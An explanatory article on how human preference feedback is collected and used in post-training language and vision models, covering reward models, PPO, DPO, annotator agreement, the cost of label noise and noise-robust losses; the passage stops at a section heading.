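# The quality and cost of human feedback in training and overseeing language and vision models

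## How human feedback is collected and used in training

In machine learning, human feedback is any person's judgment of a model's output that developers use to train or check the model. The person may choose between two answers, give a score, correct a mistake or write a critique. Developers collect feedback for language models, vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) and image generators. They use most of it in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of text.

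A pretrained language model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, gave Bush's name, then continued with almanac entries and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The best-known method of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on this difference. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text.

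### From a choice to a trained model

Take a photograph of a market stall and the prompt "Describe this picture." A vision-language model produces two responses:

- Response A: "A man stacks fruit on a market stall."
- Response B: "A man in a green apron stacks oranges on a market stall. A black cat sleeps beside the scales."

Response B describes a cat, but the dark shape beside the scales is a folded coat. The rest of B is correct, and it is more informative than response A. An annotator, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, compares the two and chooses A. This produces a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked.

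The most common way to collect feedback is to ask people to choose between two responses, according to *DxHF* (2025), a paper on annotation interfaces. Many interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to A or B before training, as Lambert notes. Other interfaces ask for a ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors who first wrote demonstrations (model answers) and then ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these overlap so heavily that a count of pairs can greatly overstate the number of separate judgments. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted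 after a single pass when the developers shuffled all the pairs together.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. Developers train it on the annotators' choices so that people need not judge every response. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

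$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the other. For the market stall, a reward model that scores A higher by 1 has a loss of 0.31, and one that scores B higher by 1 has a loss of 1.31.

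Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, meaning the model under training seen as a probability distribution over responses, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards those with high scores. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts for this step, without any human labels. The objective has two terms:

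$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. It measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from the reference π_ref, which is normally the model before this step. The penalty is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses that the current policy produces, and it starts at zero. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the average. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

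Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A higher penalty reduces this over-optimisation by limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct those errors, and training may take more steps.

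Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term involves a sum over every possible response, which is very expensive to estimate. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

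$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of response A and halves that of B, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14. The probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice rises from 50% to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The reference model inside the ratios replaces a separate penalty term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

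In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. It is also much easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO assumes that the response pairs come from the reference model and are therefore on-policy at the start of training, meaning that the model would be likely to produce them itself. This assumption often fails in practice, because developers who reuse a public dataset train on responses that another model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses.

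### What each form of feedback conveys

The annotator rejected B because of the cat, but the preference pair doesn't record that reason. Response A is also shorter, omits the apron and has "fruit" where B has "oranges", and any of these differences would explain the choice equally well. A model could learn from this pair to be brief and vague. Other forms of feedback narrow down the reasons for the choice. The table lists them roughly in order of how much information they give about response B.

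| Form | What the annotator supplies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A fresh description, written without looking at B | Whether B contains any error |
| Choice | "A is better" | Why, and by how much |
| Score | 3 out of 7 for B, 5 out of 7 for A | Why |
| Marked error | A highlight on "A black cat", with the label "not in the picture" | What the dark shape is |
| Correction | "A folded black coat lies beside the scales" | How the mistake came about |
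| Written critique | "The dark shape is a coat: you can see a sleeve. Name an animal only if you can make out a head or legs. The rest is right." | How to turn prose into a training signal |
| Rubric | Criteria for any description of this picture: names the fruit, mentions the apron, identifies the coat, adds no object that is absent | Who applies the criteria to each new response |

The demonstration comes first only because its writer never looks at B. Measured by how many alternatives it rules out, it is rich in information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its reward. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options, and a choice between two carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration singles out one response from all possible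 ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the limit in which the person never errs and a demonstration amounts to a preference for that response over every alternative. Annotators don't consider every possible description of a market stall before writing one, so this limit overstates how much information a demonstration carries.

Choices also don't record how much better one response is than another. Annotators will nearly always prefer a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that Bradley-Terry therefore assigns both improvements the same importance. They prove that no training method that uses choices alone can always find the model people would prefer overall. They instead ask annotators how much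 they would pay for the better response, which annotators reported took 6–10% longer per item. Five annotators supplied figures for more than 25,000 pairs, and training on these figures predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than training on choices. The test favours their method, because training on choices used no payment figures, but it does show that the figures are more than noise.

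Ordinary scores are regarded less favourably than choices between responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists poor calibration, inconsistency between annotators and sensitivity to the order of the examples as problems with scores. But it also gives an example in which choices are misleading. Responses of one kind are always worth 1 to the annotator. Responses of another kind are worth 10, but the annotator overlooks this 60% of the time and counts them as 0. The annotator therefore chooses the first kind more often, although the second scores 4 on average.

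Annotators can mark individual errors in an output, which shows where the problem is. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to highlight irrelevant passages and false statements in long answers and to flag missing information, and then trained one reward model for each type of error. Workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better overall, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the more concrete definitions, but the workers seldom drew the same boundaries around an error. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) expect richer feedback to be less consistent, with comparisons varying least and demonstrations most, because a demonstrator chooses from so many options.

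A corrected response and its original form a preference pair, with the corrected version preferred. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) builds pairs this way to get clearer contrasts. This should help under DPO because, if two responses share their first sentence, its probability appears in both ratios and cancels, so the update acts on the words from the edit onwards. In the market stall example, the descriptions of the apron and the oranges cancel, and the contrast begins where the coat replaces the cat.

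Written critiques explain the reason for a judgement, but neither of the loss functions above can use a critique directly. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) have a model write many revisions based on the critique, then fine-tune on the revision most similar to the feedback. With a rubric, someone writes the criteria once, and people or models can then grade any number of responses against them. Rubrics are a form of what Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback, which concerns features of an output and so may generalise more widely than a judgement of one instance. However, if the rubric omits a criterion, every response is graded without it.

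### Training signal and check

Developers also use human judgments to check a finished model before release, or to check samples of its outputs once it is running. Feedback used for training has to be right on average, because the model learns from thousands of judgments and random errors partly cancel. In a check, annotators have to catch the individual error, but they don't have to correct it. For example, the comment "there is no cat" is enough reason to hold back response B.

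InstructGPT's contractors both produced training data and evaluated the final model. They were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, which the developers said was what they really cared about. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first group. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned one group's preferences, though it doesn't rule out errors that both groups would overlook.

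Once a model is in public use, its users also supply judgments by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by picking one of several pictures from an image generator. Companies use some of these judgments for further training. Metz and colleagues caution that people who volunteer feedback tend to be very pleased or very displeased. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions that drew on written user feedback fixed the problem in question more often than revisions made without it. But a model acting as judge preferred the revisions made without feedback in most settings, so a developer who relied on that judge alone would have discarded useful feedback.

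### Four things a budget can buy

Accuracy is how often a judgment matches the standard that the developer asked the annotator to apply. The agreement rate is how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because two annotators can make the same mistake, such as labeling a coat as a cat. The developer also needs to state the standard, which depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who give evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If annotators disagree about whether a picture contains a cat, at least one of them is wrong, but if they represent a divided public, their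 disagreement may be information instead of error.

Completeness is the share of a response's real errors that the feedback identifies. If the apron in the photograph were blue, the response would contain two errors, and an annotator who marked only the cat would be entirely accurate but 50% complete. Corrective value is how fully the feedback specifies the right output. A choice between responses has little corrective value unless the better response happens to be right, a highlight on "A black cat" has some, and the sentence about the coat has a great deal. Volume is the number of separate judgments.

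A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more accurate judgments, more complete ones, ones that supply the right answer, and a larger number of them. A second annotator on the same item can raise accuracy, more reading time can raise completeness, and a written replacement provides a correction, but each takes hours that could have gone to new items. The extra time needed for more detailed feedback varies. Labellers take about three times as long to write feedback as to make a choice, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), whereas the workers in Wu and colleagues' study needed about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or stated preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the trade-offs between cost and quality, and between the richness of feedback and its efficiency, among the limits that no improvement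 within RLHF can fully remove.

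## What wrong labels do to training

A label can only be wrong by some standard, and developers often don't say which. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of an annotator's role, each of which implies a different standard. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a label is accurate when it matches what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule it whenever they disagree. If annotators provide evidence, a label is accurate when it matches a fact, which may be about public opinion, such as whether most people would find a caption offensive. If annotators have authority, there is no correct answer before they decide. Coyne likens them to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because of who made them. To have this authority, the annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must have consented to the arrangement.

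The role also determines which checks make sense. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers tests extension. Agreement between annotators is a good sign under extension or when they report facts, but it is not a test of a representative panel. A developer who dismisses panel members for disagreeing with its researchers defeats the purpose of having a panel. Coyne contrasts two 2022 projects. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly by their agreement with its researchers, using 75% as a soft threshold, and said it was aligning the model to those researchers' preferences. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

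Most instructions are less clear about which standard to apply. An annotator told to ensure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless may apply company policy, community standards or personal values, so two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. Standard reward models treat all these disagreements as noise.

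Pooling labels from people with different tastes can mislead training even if nobody makes a mistake. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that with unlimited data DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. In one example, three kinds of reader are equally common. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and the medium one only 1. But under the Bradley-Terry model the medium summary is preferred in 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others, so DPO ranks it first. To fix this, the developer needs to know at least which labels came from the same person.

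### How often annotators agree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

Two people who guess at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the agreement rate and C is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more annotators. If both answers are equally common, C is 50% and κ equals 2A − 1, so the experts' 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.428. Agreement and kappa can differ sharply when one answer dominates. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010, because nearly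 every label was the same and the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. Such high agreement doesn't show that annotators can recognise the exceptions.

Some recent image studies report higher figures. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images, and any two who both chose an image agreed 83.8% of the time. Kappa was only 0.49 when ties counted as a third answer, so leaving out ties makes annotators look more reliable than they are. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), annotators were unanimous on 73.8% of 160 image pairs, with a kappa of 0.690. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) asked annotators only which image matched the prompt better. Even on this narrow question, weighted kappa ranged from 0.405 to 0.874 between pairs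 of annotators, with an average of 0.681.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time, though there were only 29 such comparisons.

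Agreement on older text datasets was mostly in the same range or lower. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its annotators, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63% of the dialogues in HH, the 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset that many experiments below use. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gave HH pairs to 50 people recruited online, who matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

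### The price of random error

Suppose an annotator picks the wrong response with probability e, whatever the pair. If an error-free annotator would choose response A with probability p, the real one chooses it with probability p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which rearranges to

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Training learns from how far labels depart from a 50–50 split, and if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, every departure is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Suppose the more specific of two picture descriptions is better in 60% of pairs, and a developer wants enough labels for this 10-point excess over 50% to equal four standard errors. The standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5/√n for n labels, so the developer needs 400 labels if none are wrong. If 14.6% are wrong, the excess falls to about 7.1 points and the developer needs about 800.

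In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. An error rate of 10% multiplies the number needed by 1.6, 20% by 2.8, 30% by 6.3, 40% by 25 and 45% by 100.

Developers seldom know the error rate e, but they can measure agreement. Two annotators who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − e)² + e². Since 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², the multiplier on the number of labels needed is 1/(2A − 1). Agreement of 75% doubles the number of labels needed. The report experts' agreement of 71.4% multiplies it by 2.3, and the 63% for HH multiplies it by 3.8.

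Two experts who make independent errors agree with each other less often than either agrees with the correct answer, so a model can exceed the experts' agreement rate, which is often read as a limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. By the same arithmetic, if the experts' errors were independent, each expert erred on 17% of pairs. A model that was always right would then match a single expert on 83% of pairs and the majority of three on 92%.

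Clearer instructions can help as much as a large batch of extra labels. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, three annotators decided whether each response was correct. Better instructions raised the share of unanimous decisions from 61% to 75%. When annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%, and the multiplier fell from 2.1 to 1.5. The lower multiplier assumes the new instructions made annotators more accurate, not just more likely to agree.

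### Labelling new pairs or repeating old ones

A developer can also reduce errors by having three people label each pair and taking the majority. The majority is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, which at 75% agreement is 5.8%, compared with 14.6% for a single label. The multiplier falls from 2 to 1.28, so the developer in the example above needs fewer pairs (512) but more labels (1,536) than the 800 of each needed with single labels.

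Whether labelling each pair three times saves money depends on the cost of preparing a pair, which includes finding a prompt, generating two responses and screening them. Let c be that cost as a multiple of the cost of one label. Labelling 800 pairs once costs 800(c + 1), and labelling 512 pairs three times costs 512(c + 3). The two are equal when c is about 2.6, so repeated labelling is cheaper only when c is higher than that.

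| Agreement rate | Error rate | Multiplier, one label | Multiplier, majority of three | Preparation cost above which three labels pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 22.6% | 3.33 | 1.83 | 1.4 labels |
| 75% | 14.6% | 2.00 | 1.28 | 2.6 labels |
| 85% | 8.2% | 1.43 | 1.08 | 5.2 labels |

If preparing pairs costs nothing, money is always better spent on labeling new pairs than on relabeling existing ones, however careless the annotators are. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the number of pairs needed by at most a factor of 2.25, but it triples the number of labels per pair.

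It is cheaper to ask a third annotator only when the first two disagree. The majority label is the same, but at 75% agreement each pair needs 2.25 labels on average, and the break-even point drops from 2.6 to 1.2. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) similarly collected three annotations for each of its 40,000 generated images, and three more when the scores differed by two points or more. Collecting more labels per item is easier to justify for a test set, where one wrong label penalises every model that gives the right answer. *TIT-Score* (2025) had 15 annotators vote on each pair of images and accepted a result outright if 10 agreed.

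These calculations assume that each pair has a right answer, that annotators err independently and equally often on every pair, and that no single feature of a response predicts the label well. They also assume that the model learns as much from each new pair as it did from earlier ones. In practice, annotators are less consistent on close pairs, as the repeated comparisons showed. Independence matters most, because a second or third vote adds little if annotators make the same mistakes.

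### Errors that annotators share

Suppose that the shorter of two answers is better in 60% of pairs, but annotators like length and choose the shorter one only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so the result could be due to chance. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the result is ten standard errors below 50%. A model trained on the larger set will almost certainly learn that longer answers are better. The same happens when annotators share a taste for a confident tone, tidy formatting or agreement with the user, or when they all overlook the same errors.

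If two annotators always pick the longer response, they agree perfectly, so the formula above gives a multiplier of 1. Voting doesn't correct for this preference either, since the majority shares it.

Preference labels don't record why a response was chosen, so the reward model has to infer the reason, and contradictory labels seem to make it rely more on superficial features. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn from features such as text format. Wu flipped HH labels at random and found that the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. The flips were unrelated to length, but the reward models relied more on length as the useful signal weakened.

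Asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Wu had 50 participants choose between two responses and then justify their choice on a second page. In 200 trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, then praised as specific and accurate a garbled replacement that called Lucifer a planet. Because the swap came after the choice, 91% is not an error rate for the labels. But the justifications participants wrote for responses they had rejected matched the genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer could not have used length or timing to pick out the bad labels.

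### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers measure the damage from wrong labels by reversing a known share of the pairs in a preference dataset and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. It supplied the correct labels, so the error rate was known exactly, and it later judged the trained policy. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogues, with error rates from 5% to 50%. Below 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at an error rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels contain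 no information, training made the model slightly worse.

This curve has the shape that the derivation predicts. A dataset with more labels than it needs can still be large enough when 30% of them are wrong, which raises the number needed sixfold, but not when 45% are wrong, which raises it a hundredfold.

Newer models show a similar decline. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in HH and in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B and used GPT-5 as the judge. DPO's win rate fell by 5 to 9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 16 to 19 points with 40% flipped. They also tested reward models by having each one pick the best of 20 responses. On HH, Llama's win rate fell from 80.0% with no flips to 78.3% with 20% flipped and 69.7% with 40% flipped.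 Qwen's fell from 63.4% to 55.5% and then 43.9%, so with 40% flipped its picks were worse than a default response.

Such experiments flip labels in data that already contains errors. If HH's researchers and crowd workers erred equally often, their 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. Flipping 20% of labels at random would raise that rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. Real datasets may therefore be closer to the steep part of the curve than one would infer from the stated flip rates.

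A reward model's accuracy is a poor warning sign of wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while their confidence shrank. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips shrink the difference in scores without reversing it. Wu found that this difference halved at 16% flips for a model of 86 million parameters and at 33% for one of 2 billion. If it shrank by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, it would halve at 25%. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% at 30% flips.

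A developer can offset shrinkage on its own by lowering β, because the best policy under the penalised objective depends on r/β and halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β. Lowering β doesn't correct the order of responses that the reward model now ranks wrongly. Wu used reward models trained on flipped labels to select from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selections with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The gain from selection shrank as more labels were flipped, and it disappeared at 50%. But the scores that the models trained on flipped labels assigned to their own selections kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

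Some studies replace labels with random ones instead of reversing them. In a two-way choice, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels is like reversing 25%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which uses graded labels, replacing half of them lowered a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to guessing.

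Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward and nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. But Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between errors spread evenly and errors concentrated on close pairs. The studies' designs probably explain the different results. Gao's simulated annotators made more errors on close pairs but were still right more often than not, so their labels were correct on average. Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the model a consistent wrong rule. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it, as one would expect if most of those labels were already wrong.

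### What noise-robust losses can repair

Several training losses allow for wrong labels. The simplest is label smoothing, which treats each label as right with probability 1 − e instead of 1. The loss can then no longer approach zero, and extreme confidence does not lower it.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) goes further and corrects for flips at an assumed rate e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the corrected loss as

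$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

With 20% of labels flipped (e = 20%), the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the label as given minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving exactly the loss on correct labels. This removes the bias from flipped labels, but dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies chance fluctuations along with the signal, so training still needs more labels.

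Wang and colleagues instead limit how much any one pair can matter. With Δ for the difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected response, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

where e^Δ is the exponential function and the e in a is the error rate. Under DPO, the loss on a pair that the model ranks the wrong way grows without limit. Here it stops at log(1/a), or 1.39 for an error rate of 20%. If Δ is −5, DPO's gradient is 0.99 and this one's is 0.02, so training practically ignores a label that contradicts the model so strongly. That is useful if the label is wrong. If the label is right and the model is badly mistaken, training ignores the correction too.

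The table gives the win rates that Wang and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-3B against the model before preference training.

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, no flips | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Corrected for flips | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
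| Limited per pair | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing barely helped, but the other two losses helped a lot. They also beat DPO by 14 points on TL;DR with no labels flipped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset, but the losses may train better for other reasons, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations without a clean dataset. *ROPO* (2024) found that the flip-corrected loss did not reliably help. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that it slowed the decline in performance on safety preferences, but the decline was still noticeable at higher flip rates. All three papers propose a competing loss of their own, so none of these comparisons is independent.

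Developers can also discard doubtful pairs instead of changing the loss. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a reward model was at least 80% confident. This removed more than half the data but still improved the policy when errors fell mainly on pairs close in quality. It did not help when errors were spread evenly, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate as the full set. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels. Developers don't have such a model, so they would probably gain less.

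The flip-corrected loss also needs a value for e. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes that the developer knows it and suggests using cross-validation to find it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends values between 5% and 20%, below the 25% that HH's agreement rate implies. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss tolerates a guess that is too high, as long as it stays below 50%. Instead of using a single error rate, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, estimate the probability that one response is preferred in each pair, then penalise the model for being confident where that probability is near 50%. They argue that more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about human preferences. This is true of uncertainty from ambiguous goals and real disagreement, but more data does average out careless slips.

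Errors that depend on the content of the responses are harder to handle. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a neural network module to estimate from each pair's content how likely its label is to be flipped. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on HH with labels flipped either at random or in favor of shorter responses. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO, an established loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking collapses under a small change to the model, declined more gradually.

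Annotators who wrongly favour short answers and annotators who rightly value brevity can produce exactly the same dataset, so no choice of loss lets a developer distinguish the two from the labels alone. The developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as labels from experts who have checked each answer against the facts.

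## Errors that human evaluators miss

An annotator can correctly choose the better of two responses even though it contains errors. Suppose the man in the market photograph wears a blue apron, and a model produces these two descriptions:

- Response C: "A man in a green apron stacks oranges on a market stall."
- Response D: "A man stacks oranges on a market stall. A black cat sleeps beside the scales."

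Response C gets a colour wrong and response D invents an animal, so an annotator is right to prefer C. But training on that preference raises the probability of all of response C, including the green apron, because the label doesn't mark the colour as an error.

Annotators can also miss errors when they correct a model's text. An annotator might change "cat" to "coat" in an image description but overlook an apron wrongly described as green earlier in the text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the original text with the corrected one. The words before the edit are the same in both, so they cancel, and the model learns nothing about the apron. If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on the corrected text, training raises the probability of every word in it, including "green", and the model learns the wrong colour.

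Suppose a response has three errors and the annotator catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that the corrected response has no errors is 0.8³, or about 51%. So although the annotator catches 80% of errors on average, nearly half of the corrected responses still contain at least one. The table shows this probability for other values.

| Chance of catching each error | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors | 10 errors |
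|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The share of corrected responses that are free of errors depends on whether an annotator's misses are independent. An annotator who catches every error in 80% of responses and skims the rest also catches 80% of errors, but leaves 80% of the corrected responses clean. A second annotator who works independently would raise the share of clean responses from 51% to 88%, because an error would remain only if both missed it. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since an error that one person overlooks tends to be hard for the next person too.

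Evaluators also miss errors when they check only the final answer. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, researchers at Meta collected responses to exam and mathematics questions about images, kept those that reached the right answer, and asked subject experts to read the reasoning. The experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of these responses.

### How much annotators overlook

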